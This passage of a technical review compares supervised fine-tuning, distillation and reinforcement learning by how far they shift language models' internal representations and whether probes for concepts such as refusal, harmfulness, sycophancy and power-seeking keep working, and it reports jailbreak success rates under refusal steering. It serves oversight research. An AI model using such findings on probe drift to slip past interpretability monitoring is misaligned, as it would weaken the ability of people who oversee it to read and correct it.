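The correlations say less about what happens within either training method. They pool runs that changed a lot with runs that barely changed, which can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose half the runs cluster around no change in either measure, and the other half around a change of four standard deviations in both, where the standard deviation is the spread within a cluster. Even if the two measures are unrelated within each cluster, the pooled correlation is

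$$\frac{4^2/4}{1 + 4^2/4} = 0.8.$$

Checkpoints from a single run have a similar problem, because any two quantities that grow during training will be correlated. The checkpoints are also not independent. The intervals are about as wide as 20 independent points per concept would give, but all the points come from four starting models, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The measurements over time also suggest that a model can move back towards its old behaviour without returning to its old representation. During SFT, some behaviours, including sycophancy, moved away from the starting model early on and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving away. Checking behaviour may therefore be an unreliable way to decide whether a probe is still valid.

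For power-seeking and sycophancy, greater separation went with a lower behavioural score. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent the absence of the behaviour, or that the behavioural metric may run the opposite way. The first explanation does not work for this measure, because the distance between two means is the same whichever is subtracted from the other. Whatever the explanation, a user who saw the separation for power-seeking shrink would need data from earlier runs to know what change in behaviour to expect.

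These results do not establish that the reduced separation causes the change in behaviour, because SFT could produce both through unrelated effects on the weights. A direct test would be to push the two classes apart again in the SFT model, for example by adding the refusal direction on harmful prompts, and check whether refusals return to their original rate.

### Adding a KL penalty to SFT

The penalised SFT runs added a KL term like GRPO's to the SFT loss, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference and $\beta$ as the weight. The penalty reduced the changes in behaviour. Over 112 detailed scores for the two 3B models, the mean absolute change fell from 4.68 points without a penalty to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29 points at $\beta$ = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50. The number of clear shifts was 32 without a penalty and 33, 27 and 13 at the same three values of $\beta$.

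The penalty also restored some separation. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on MATH, the refusal ratio rose from 0.87 at $\beta$ = 0.05 to 0.92 at higher $\beta$. Both figures come from penalised runs, so they do not show the full difference between plain and penalised SFT. In the example above, a rise from 0.87 to 0.92 with no rotation would raise the old probe's AUC from 0.89 to 0.90, a small gain for reading the concept even if the improvement in behaviour is worth having.

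The RL runs had a KL penalty as well, with $\beta$ = 0.005. Elcock and colleagues found that even the penalised SFT runs preserved behaviour less well than RL did, although their coefficients were 10 to 100 times larger. That suggests the penalty was not the main reason RL changed the models less. The coefficients are not directly comparable, however, because the penalty is added to a different training objective in each method. An RL run without the penalty would settle the question more directly. (The next section covers why a KL penalty, or training on the model's own answers, might limit drift in general.)

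### How closely the runs resemble distillation and RL from a base

Elcock and colleagues used the same starting models and problems for both methods, but their experiment differed from the training of reasoning models in several ways that affect how far the result applies.

The starting models were chat models, and some of the seven concepts, most clearly refusal, may owe much of their strength to chat training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows the released checkpoints of OLMo, an open model, through SFT, preference training and RLVR. The base model rarely refused, and removing its refusal direction had a negligible effect. By the SFT checkpoint, a direction controlled refusal, and the directions at all later checkpoints stayed highly aligned with the final one. So neither preference training nor RLVR seems to have rotated the refusal direction much in that model,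 but these results don't concern a direction from the base model.

The SFT data also differed from a distillation set. The reference solutions in MATH and TACO are much shorter than the traces from a model like DeepSeek-R1, and they contain little of the hesitation and backtracking that distilled models learn. The RL runs limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so they did not produce long reasoning either. Training on a few thousand tokens of teacher reasoning per problem might change the directions more than these solutions did, or it might change them less if a trace from another language model is closer to what the student would have written than a terse reference solution is.

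The amount of training differed too:

| Setting | SFT on MATH | RL on MATH | SFT on TACO | RL on TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| Optimizer steps | 351 | 150 | 420 | 200 |
| Passes through the data | 3 | about 2.6 | 10 | about 8.4 |

Both methods used the AdamW optimizer, which scales each step to roughly the learning rate, so the learning rate summed over all steps is a crude measure of how far the weights could have moved. If the SFT schedule decayed to zero, this sum was larger for SFT than for RL, by a factor of about 4.7 on MATH and 2.1 on TACO. The mean change in behaviour was about 3.2 times as large for SFT, averaged over both tasks. Some or even most of the difference between the methods could come from the larger updates. A simple check would be to repeat the SFT runs at the RL learning rate, or to compare SFT and RL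 checkpoints that have improved equally on the task.

Each combination of model, method and task had only one run, so the results don't show how much repeated runs would differ. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) repeated SFT and GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B with different random seeds. They compared which pairs of sparse-autoencoder features tended to be active together, on a scale from 0 (the same strongest pairs) to 1 (none in common). The SFT runs were 0.057 to 0.061 from the starting model and 0.034 to 0.038 from one another. The GRPO runs were 0.034 to 0.039 from the starting model and 0.035 to 0.039 from one another, so GRPO training changed this measure no more than rerunning it with a different seed did.

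Chen and colleagues did not measure concept directions, and they used SFT to train small added matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of all the weights, so their noise estimates do not apply exactly here. Still, the estimates suggest which of Elcock and colleagues' findings are reliable. The overall difference between SFT and RL appears across four models and two tasks, so it would probably appear again in a repeat experiment. A single pair of ratios, such as 0.87 and 0.92 in one model, could easily change.

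### Refusal directions after training on reasoning chains

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) ran a separate controlled test of one of these differences, the lack of reasoning traces in the SFT data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, with and without written reasoning. The data were 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset. In the reasoning version, each answer came after an explanation, written by GPT-4o, of why the request was safe or harmful. They also trained versions with ORPO, which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. They didn't include RL on the model's own answers, so the experiment doesn't show how RLVR would compare.

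The refusal direction in each model was the mean difference over 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and the directions were compared layer by layer. Plain SFT, ORPO and SFT with reasoning all moved the direction away from the base model's. In all three model families, the directions after plain SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the direction's relative size peaked in particular layers after plain SFT but rose gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning.

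Timing might explain part of this. A model that reasons first does not refuse until many tokens after the prompt ends, so its activations at the end of the prompt may contain less information about the coming refusal. But timing cannot easily explain the result for Llama. In Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the Llama model trained on reasoning often refused direct harmful requests without writing any reasoning, and its direction still differed.

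The model components behind refusal also changed. Nguyen and colleagues replaced one component's activations on a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one (activation patching) and measured how much the model shifted between refusing and complying. After plain SFT, the most important component they found in Llama was an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33. After SFT with reasoning, it was the feed-forward block of layer 31, which promoted refusal with an effect of +0.90.

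They then steered each model towards refusal with its own direction and measured how often jailbreak prompts still succeeded. The table compares no steering with the highest strength they used. They included MMLU, a general knowledge exam, to check whether steering damaged the model.

| Model and training | Layers steered | Jailbreak success | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT | Strongest direction | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
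| Gemma-2-9B, SFT with reasoning | Strongest direction | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | Strongest direction | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | Largest causal effect | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT with reasoning | Both (the same layers) | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |

SFT on reasoning data had no consistent effect on how easily these models could be steered. It made Gemma easier to steer and Qwen much harder. The Llama results don't allow a useful comparison because moderate steering reduced MMLU accuracy to between 0% and 4% after every kind of training.

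Nguyen and colleagues describe all three starting points as base models, but their appendix calls Qwen3-8B a reasoning model. They turned its thinking mode on for SFT with reasoning and off for the other two methods. Liu and Sreedhar's test of this model showed that changing the mode alone can stop a direction from transferring, so the mode difference could account for some of the differences in Qwen.

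Adding reasoning to SFT data can change a concept's direction in a way that plain SFT doesn't, so Elcock and colleagues' SFT runs are a poor substitute for distilled models. But the reasoning in Nguyen and colleagues' data was about whether to refuse, so the change in the refusal direction is unsurprising. Long traces about mathematics might affect it far less. Nguyen and colleagues also steered each model with a direction computed from that same model, so they did not test whether the base model's vector still worked.

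### Matched runs that start from a base model

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing distillation with RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B by both methods on identical data, using a teacher's full reasoning traces as the SFT targets. They examined features from a sparse crosscoder rather than named concepts. A sparse crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once, in which every feature has one direction in each model. SFT produced many features nearly exclusive to one of the two models, while RL produced few.

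They measured how exclusive a feature was by comparing the lengths of its two directions:

$$\frac{\lVert w_{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert w_{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert w_{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}.$$

A score near 1 means the feature exists almost only in the tuned model, and 0.5 means the two directions are equally long. Like the separation ratio, this score does not measure angles. A feature whose direction turned by 60 degrees but kept the same length would still score 0.5 and count as shared. The result is consistent with RL preserving more of the base model's directions, but it does not establish that any particular direction, such as the one for truth or harmfulness, stayed the same.

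*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports the same ordering for structures associated with particular behaviours: SFT moved them farther from the base model than RL did. When RL started from an SFT checkpoint, the model largely stayed in the region where SFT had left it. If this holds more widely, models trained with SFT and then RL should have similar geometry to SFT models, and a user could infer little from the final RL stage about whether an old probe still works.

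Models trained on the same questions can still learn different amounts. After training, Shi and colleagues' Qwen3-4B scored 77.0% on MATH500 with RL and 68.4% with SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a similar comparison in which SFT scored 95.1% and GRPO at most 86.6%. The paper cautions against ranking the two methods in general because the reward design, the number of generated tokens and the total compute were not fully matched. Comparisons of concept directions need the same caution, since the method that taught the model more may also have moved its activations more.

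These matched experiments lack a fixed probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* compares fixed and refitted probes for the model's record of which task in the prompt belongs to which person or object. But its SFT measurements come from OLMo-2-7B and its RL measurements from a run on Olmo-3-7B, so differences between the models are mixed up with differences between the methods. Fitting a probe on Qwen2.5-7B and applying it to SFT and RL versions of that model, like those of Shi and colleagues, would avoid this problem.

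## Drift of whole representations, and why reinforcement learning may cause less of it

SFT and RL can also be compared without choosing a particular concept, by measuring how far a model's activations on fixed text have moved from those of its starting model. RL usually produces less of this activation drift than SFT, so it is plausible that concept directions survive RL better. But most of this evidence measures drift in the average activation, while a concept direction is the difference between two averages, so either can change a lot while the other stays the same.

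### One base model, trained on the same mathematics by both methods

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three models from Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. They distilled two of them by SFT on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. One learned from the teacher's thinking-mode solutions, which include a long chain of reasoning, and the other from its non-thinking-mode solutions. They trained the third with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

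Their measure of drift is the PCA shift. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At each layer $i$, Huan and colleagues took the activations on a fixed set of questions and averaged their coordinates along the first two of these directions. If $m_{i,1}$ and $m_{i,2}$ are the averages in the base model, $m'_{i,1}$ and $m'_{i,2}$ those in the trained model, and $L$ the number of layers, the PCA shift is

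$$d = \sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(m'_{i,1}-m_{i,1})\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(m'_{i,2}-m_{i,2})\Big)^2}.$$

The table gives the mean shift on three groups of benchmarks and the average accuracy on two of them. "Other reasoning" includes science, coding and planning. "Non-reasoning" includes reading comprehension and following formatting instructions.

| Model | Shift, mathematics | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, non-reasoning |
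|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.7% | 45.7% |
| SFT, non-thinking solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| SFT, thinking solutions | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 49.8% | 21.1% |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.8% | 53.2% |

On both kinds of reasoning question, the RL-trained model's representations drifted about half as far as those of the model distilled from thinking solutions. The RL-trained model also learned slightly more mathematics, so its smaller drift doesn't mean it learned less.

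On non-reasoning questions, however, these two models had almost equal PCA shifts, 36.9 and 38.2, even though the RL-trained model gained 7.5 points of accuracy and the distilled model lost 24.6. The size of the PCA shift therefore does not reflect this large difference in behaviour.

The formula has a weakness that could contribute to this. It averages signed movements over the layers, so movements in different layers can cancel. Because the sign of a principal direction is arbitrary, whether two layers' movements add up or cancel is partly accidental.

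The models' output probabilities differ more clearly. On MATH500, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.372 for the model trained on non-thinking solutions and 0.084 for the RL-trained model. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the values were 0.283 and 0.019. Huan and colleagues also asked for an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting, then checked how the base model would have ranked each token of the reply. For the RL-trained model, 14 tokens had a different rank, including the double angle brackets that the prompt specified. For the SFT model, 158 did, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively". Part of that difference comes from the SFT model's long reasoning about the email, which produces more tokens that can differ.

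A small KL penalty might have limited drift in the RL models in Elcock and colleagues' matched runs, but Huan and colleagues' RL run used no penalty and still drifted less than SFT. However, Huan and colleagues set the learning rate 50 times higher for SFT (0.00005 compared with 0.000001). Both methods went through roughly 140 batches, and RL made four smaller updates on each. If the rates stayed constant, the learning rate summed over all updates was about 12 times as large for SFT, which may explain some of its extra drift.

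### Drift in released models

Huan and colleagues also measured the PCA shift in models that other groups had released. The values have the same units as the activations, so they are hard to compare across different starting models. These are the most useful cases:

| Reasoning model | Starting model | Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-Reasoner, SFT version | Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 7.9 | 10.5 | 118.2 |
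| General-Reasoner | Qwen3-14B-Base | RL | 2.9 | 4.6 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT | 38.8 | 27.4 | 42.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| S1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | 9.8 | 15.5 | 205.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | 409.9 | 484.2 | 5228.2 |
| S1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT | 2.4 | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

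The two General-Reasoner models are a second matched pair. Huan and colleagues trained the SFT version on a teacher model's solutions to the 232,000 questions used to train the original RL model. RL again produced less drift, by a factor of about 2 to 3.

The variation among SFT models is much larger than that. S1.1-7B and OpenThinker3-7B started from the same model, but OpenThinker3-7B moved about 42 times as far on mathematics. At 32B, the SFT model S1.1 moved about as little on mathematics as the RL-trained DAPO model.

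An RL-trained model can drift further than one trained with SFT when their training data differ. The four models in Huan and colleagues' two matched experiments all start from Qwen3-14B-Base. On non-reasoning questions, the RL-trained General-Reasoner moved 64.8, while the model distilled from thinking solutions to mathematics problems moved 38.2. On mathematics, the SFT version of General-Reasoner moved 7.9, slightly less than the 8.5 of Huan and colleagues' own RL-trained model.

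The tiny values for SimpleRL-Zoo agree with Tsatsos's preliminary run, in which these models' activations had hardly changed on short prompts. In Huan and colleagues' data, the same holds for mathematics questions, but the data don't cover the solutions that the models write.

### Why reinforcement learning might stay closer to its base

The main explanation for why RL may cause less drift is that it reinforces answers the model already produces, while SFT trains the model to produce text to which it initially assigns low probability. Huan and colleagues suggest this explanation for their own results.

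A small example shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.2 to a correct answer of its own and 0.001 to the teacher's correct answer. Training could make the model always give the first answer or always give the second. Either would earn full marks. The KL divergence of the new model from the base is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)}.$$

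If the trained model puts all its probability on one answer, its KL divergence from the base model is the negative logarithm of the base model's probability for that answer. This is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the model's own answer and $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$ nats for the teacher's.

The model can keep more than one correct answer. If the base model's correct answers have a total probability of $p$, any model that is always correct must have a KL divergence from the base model of at least $-\ln p$, or about 1.2 nats when $p = 0.3$. It reaches this minimum by dropping the wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions. A model that imitates one fixed teacher answer cannot keep those proportions.

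RLVR tends to find solutions close to the starting model because it can only reinforce answers that the model samples. With 16 samples per question, as in Huan and colleagues' RL run, an answer with probability 0.2 appears at least once 97% of the time, while one with probability 0.001 appears only 1.6% of the time. RLVR isn't guaranteed to find the nearest solution, however, because the reward treats all correct answers alike.

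Real reasoning traces have thousands of tokens, so each is far less probable than the traces in the example. The comparison between methods still holds if the base model is much less likely to produce a teacher's traces than its own.

All of this concerns output probabilities. Whether activations also stay closer is a separate empirical question.

### An experiment that changed only the source of the text

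Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) provide some of that evidence in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*. They trained models to recover from errors in their own reasoning. They took a correct solution, replaced a short passage with a plausible but misleading one, and rewarded the model if it still reached the right answer. Recoveries were rare at first, so RL alone had little to reinforce. They therefore added a small imitation term that trained the model on short passages repairing the error.

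GPT-5 wrote the repairs in one version, and the model wrote its own in the other. The models assigned lower probability to GPT-5's repairs than to their own repairs of similar length. Li and colleagues then measured the PCA shift on fixed questions from the TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA benchmarks. GPT-5's repairs caused a larger shift and a larger drop in accuracy on these questions.

Qwen3-4B drifted more when trained with GPT-5's repairs than with its own, but it did not learn more. It solved 61.4% of grade-school problems despite a misleading passage, compared with 98.2% after training with its own repairs.

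This is better evidence for the explanation than a comparison of SFT with RL, because both versions used the same RL objective and the same kind of imitation. But the models were already reasoning models, so it does not directly show what happens when training starts from a base model.

Li and colleagues got the self-written repairs by showing the model the correct passage next to the misleading one, then trained it to write the repairs without that help. The result therefore suggests that drift depends on the probability the model assigns to the training text, whether or not it would have sampled that text in normal use. If a student already assigns high probability to a teacher's text, that teacher might cause less drift than DeepSeek-R1 does.

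Huan and colleagues' non-thinking model fits the explanation less well. Solutions without a thinking phase should look more like a base model's own solutions, yet training on them caused three times as much drift on non-reasoning questions as training on thinking solutions. The explanation could still be right if the base model assigned the non-thinking solutions lower probability, but the PCA shifts alone don't indicate that it did.

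### Rotation in the weight matrices

Some researchers look for the source of drift in the weights. Any weight matrix $W$ can be written as

$$W = \sum_j \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top},$$

which is its singular value decomposition. The matrix measures how much of each direction $v_j$ the input contains, multiplies that amount by the singular value $\sigma_j$, and writes the result along $u_j$. Training can change the sizes $\sigma_j$ or rotate the singular vectors $u_j$ and $v_j$.

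Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, studied both kinds of change in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. A second test changed their values to 11, 12 and 13 to see whether the model had learned arithmetic it could use under new rules.

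SFT on fixed solutions at first raised accuracy under the new rules, but further SFT lowered it, even as accuracy under the original rules kept rising. The peak came early, at checkpoint 140 for Llama. RL recovered some of the lost accuracy when it started from certain later checkpoints, but it rarely exceeded the early SFT peak.

Jin and colleagues then put parts of the old weights back into the trained models. Restoring the old singular values had almost no effect on accuracy, but restoring the old singular vectors had a large effect, more so in Llama than in Qwen. They conclude that rotation of the singular vectors matters more than changes in the singular values.

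The experiment shows that training changed the matrices by rotating their singular vectors, but not that rotation is more harmful than another change of the same size. The singular values changed by at most about 0.005, so restoring a matrix's old singular vectors undoes nearly all of its training, and a large effect is expected. RL also rotated the singular vectors, and restoring the pre-RL vectors reduced Llama's accuracy under both sets of rules.

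*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests the idea more directly by limiting the rotation during SFT. The method adds a penalty to the usual loss for each weight matrix:

$$\lambda\,\big\lVert U_k^{\top}(W - W_0)V_k \big\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $W_0$ is the starting matrix, the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are its $k$ leading singular vectors, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty discourages changes to how the matrix maps its leading input directions to its leading output directions, but leaves the other blocks free to change. The experiments used $k = 768$ and trained three instruction-tuned models on OpenR1-Math, a dataset from an open project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1.

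The penalty reduced the rotation of the leading singular vectors in all three models. It also usually kept average activations closer to the starting model's than plain SFT did. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy in mathematics rose from 36.5% to 37.8% with plain SFT and to 39.2% with the penalty. Average accuracy on six benchmarks outside mathematics fell from 54.1% to 52.7% with plain SFT and to 53.4% with the penalty.

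The same SFT text can therefore cause more or less drift, depending on which weight changes the training allows. A developer who wants old probes to keep working could perhaps limit drift without switching to RL, much as Elcock and colleagues reduced changes in behaviour with a KL penalty.

Limiting drift can also prevent learning. When $k$ covers every singular vector, the penalty applies equally to all changes to the matrix. In that setting, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's mathematics score rose only from 17.6% to 18.2%, whereas it reached 26.0% at $k = 768$.

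One result from the same experiments counts against the explanation based on unlikely text. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, one of the comparison methods, multiplies each token's contribution to the SFT update by the probability the model already gives that token, so unlikely tokens count for much less. This should reduce drift. In the plots for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, however, this method often moved the average activations furthest from the starting model. Yet its accuracy outside mathematics fell the least, from 47.3% to 43.8%, compared with a fall to 41.1% for plain SFT. So more drift does not always mean more lost ability, even among models trained on the same data.

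Rotation of singular vectors is also not a direct measure of how far a concept direction rotates. The published rotation averages cover seven kinds of weight matrix, and only two, the attention output and the last matrix of the feed-forward block, write to the residual stream. The output directions $u_j$ of the other five lie in spaces that residual-stream probes do not read. A concept direction at a given layer depends on all the earlier layers, so even a large rotation in one matrix may leave it almost unchanged.

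### From overall drift to a concept direction

Suppose half the texts contain a concept, and training moves the average activation of those texts by $\delta^{+}$ and of the others by $\delta^{-}$. Then

$$\text{movement of the overall average} = \frac{\delta^{+}+\delta^{-}}{2}, \qquad \text{change in the concept's mean difference} = \delta^{+}-\delta^{-}.$$

The PCA shift summarises how far the overall average representation moves, but the survival of a concept direction depends on how the two classes move relative to each other. If both classes move together, the average can move far without changing the direction. The direction can also change while the average stays the same, if the classes move by equal amounts in opposite directions.

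Using only two principal components hides even more. The few very large coordinates that led Tsatsos to rescale the activations can also determine those components. Suppose a layer has two coordinates with standard deviations of 100 and 50, and two ordinary ones with standard deviations of 1 within each class. The concept lies along the third coordinate, with class means at −1 and +1, and a base probe reads only that coordinate. The PCA shift then depends only on the first two coordinates.

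| Change during training | PCA shift at this layer | Rotation of the concept direction | AUC of the base probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes move by 200 along the first coordinate | 200 | 0° | 0.92 |
| The classes move apart by 2 along the fourth coordinate | 0 | 45° | 0.92 |
| Both class means move to 0 on the third coordinate | 0 | Undefined, because the classes coincide | 0.50 |

The largest shift in the table is harmless, and the change that destroys the probe does not register.

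Activations can often move a long way without harming a probe because most of the movement is at right angles to the probe's weights. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, a movement in a random direction typically has about 1/64 of its length along a given probe's weights. Training does not move activations at random, but this helps explain how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B can have a PCA shift of 38.8 on mathematics questions while its base model's probe for harmful requests keeps almost all of its AUC.

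A shift shared by both classes can make a probe's old threshold wrong, as it probably did on the distilled models. Large drift is therefore a better reason to recheck the threshold than to discard the direction.

Small drift gives firmer reassurance if the measure compares each text's full activation before and after training. The change in a probe's score can be no larger than the length of the activation's movement times the length of the probe's weight vector:

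$$|w\cdot h' - w\cdot h| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h'-h\rVert.$$

No such limit follows from a small PCA shift, because averaging and projection have already discarded most of the movement.

Even the limit for full activations can be loose. Suppose activations have a length of 100 and a concept's class means lie 2 apart along the probe's weights. A movement of 1% has a length of 1. If it carried each class straight towards the other, the means would meet and the probe would do no better than chance. The SimpleRL-Zoo models moved by a similar proportion in Tsatsos's preliminary run, so their small drift alone could not rule out this failure. Testing the probe itself ruled it out for harmful requests.

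## Differences in data, amount of training and base model that could explain the results

The public distilled and RL-trained models differ in much more than the training method. DeepSeek gave its distilled models more updates, higher learning rates and broader data than the RL-trained models received, and the distilled models ended up far better at mathematics. Most of these differences would make RL look better at preserving concept directions than it is, though a few could do the opposite.

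### How developers trained the public models

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper, gives the fullest account of DeepSeek's training recipe. It covers the distilled models and Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from Qwen2.5-32B with RL. The other rows come from Hu and colleagues and from Zeng and colleagues.

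| Model | Exact base | Training data | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 804,745 samples | SFT, 2–3 passes, initial learning rate 0.00008 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Same | SFT, 2–3 passes, 0.00005 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Same | SFT, 2–3 passes, 0.00007 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Same | SFT, 2–3 passes, 0.00006 |
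| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics, code and science problems | RL, over 10,000 updates, 0.000002 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | About 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems | RL, 1,200 updates, 0.000001 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten bases, including the four used for the distilled models above | About 8,000 problems per run, from GSM8K and MATH | RL, with large gains by iteration 80 on one base and 100 on another |

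QwQ-32B also starts from Qwen2.5-32B, but Venhoff and colleagues class its training as mixed, so it belongs in neither group.

DeepSeek's 804,745 samples are mostly long solutions to mathematics and coding problems, but more than a fifth are general requests. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Type of sample | Number | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
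| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The supplement says in one place that the whole set was generated with DeepSeek-R1, but its detailed account gives other sources. The reasoning samples came from an earlier checkpoint, taken after the first of DeepSeek-R1's two RL stages. DeepSeek kept only correct answers and removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. The general samples include writing, factual questions and translation. DeepSeek took some of them from the SFT data of its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, and for some tasks had DeepSeek-V3 write a chain of reasoning before the answer.

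### Amount of training

At DeepSeek's batch size of 64, two to three passes through the data take about 25,000 to 38,000 updates. The learning rate fell gradually to a tenth of its initial value, averaging about 0.000033 for the 32B model. Summed over all updates, the learning rate comes to 0.8 to 1.2. The same sum for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B is about 0.0011, which is 700 to 1,100 times smaller. The corresponding sums differed by a factor of at most about 5 in Elcock and colleagues' matched runs and about 12 in Huan and colleagues' runs.

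The sum is a crude measure, and it assumes that DeepSeek used the same kind of optimizer, but a factor of several hundred is hard to ignore. Even if distillation and RL damaged old probes equally per unit of weight change, the probes would still do much worse on the distilled models. Tsatsos cites a related finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that RL fine-tuning changes only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters and leaves the rest essentially unchanged. This could be partly because RL runs use such small learning rates.

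The bias is weaker for DeepSeek's own RL run. If its learning rate stayed constant, the sum is about 0.02, or 40 to 60 times smaller than for the distilled 32B model.

The number of training steps alone can be a misleading measure of how much RL training a model received. Hu and colleagues report that Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B beat DeepSeek's RL run on three benchmarks with a tenth of the training steps. But each of their steps used 8,192 sampled answers, compared with 512 in DeepSeek's run, so their main training stage used about 9 million answers in total, while DeepSeek's run used about 5 million.

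### Final ability

The distilled models also learned much more mathematics than the SimpleRL-Zoo models that Tsatsos tried. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

| Base model | Base | SimpleRL-Zoo version | DeepSeek-R1-Distill version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6% | 23.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.6% | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.4% | 80.2% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.6% | 82.4% | 94.3% |

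Zeng and colleagues measured the scores in the first two columns, and DeepSeek measured those in the third. They used different prompts and sampling, so small differences between their scores mean little. Distillation raised the Llama base model's score by 52 points even on Venhoff and colleagues' figures, which start from a higher base score, while RL raised it by about 9 in Zeng and colleagues' test.

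DeepSeek's 32B comparison is fairer because the same developer trained and tested both models. Guo and colleagues ran it to find out whether large-scale RL without a teacher could match distillation.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B-Zero (RL) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
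| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2% | 57.2% |

After RL, this model scored close to the distilled one on MATH500 but 25.6 points lower on AIME 2024. Two models can therefore look equally capable on an easy benchmark but differ widely on a harder one, so a comparison "at equal accuracy" needs a benchmark on which neither model is near the maximum score.

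The difference in ability probably favours RL as well. But it can't fully explain the results, because Huan and colleagues' RL-trained model drifted less on reasoning questions even though it learned at least as much mathematics.

### Breadth of the data and the teacher's style

The SimpleRL-Zoo runs used only school and competition mathematics. Prompts about violence or privacy are very different from that data, so little in the RL training would directly change how the model represents them. DeepSeek's distillation set contains nearly 178,000 general samples, which are much closer to the prompts that Tsatsos used. Distillation on this broader data should therefore change the model's representations of those prompts more than RL does, which again favours RL in the comparison.

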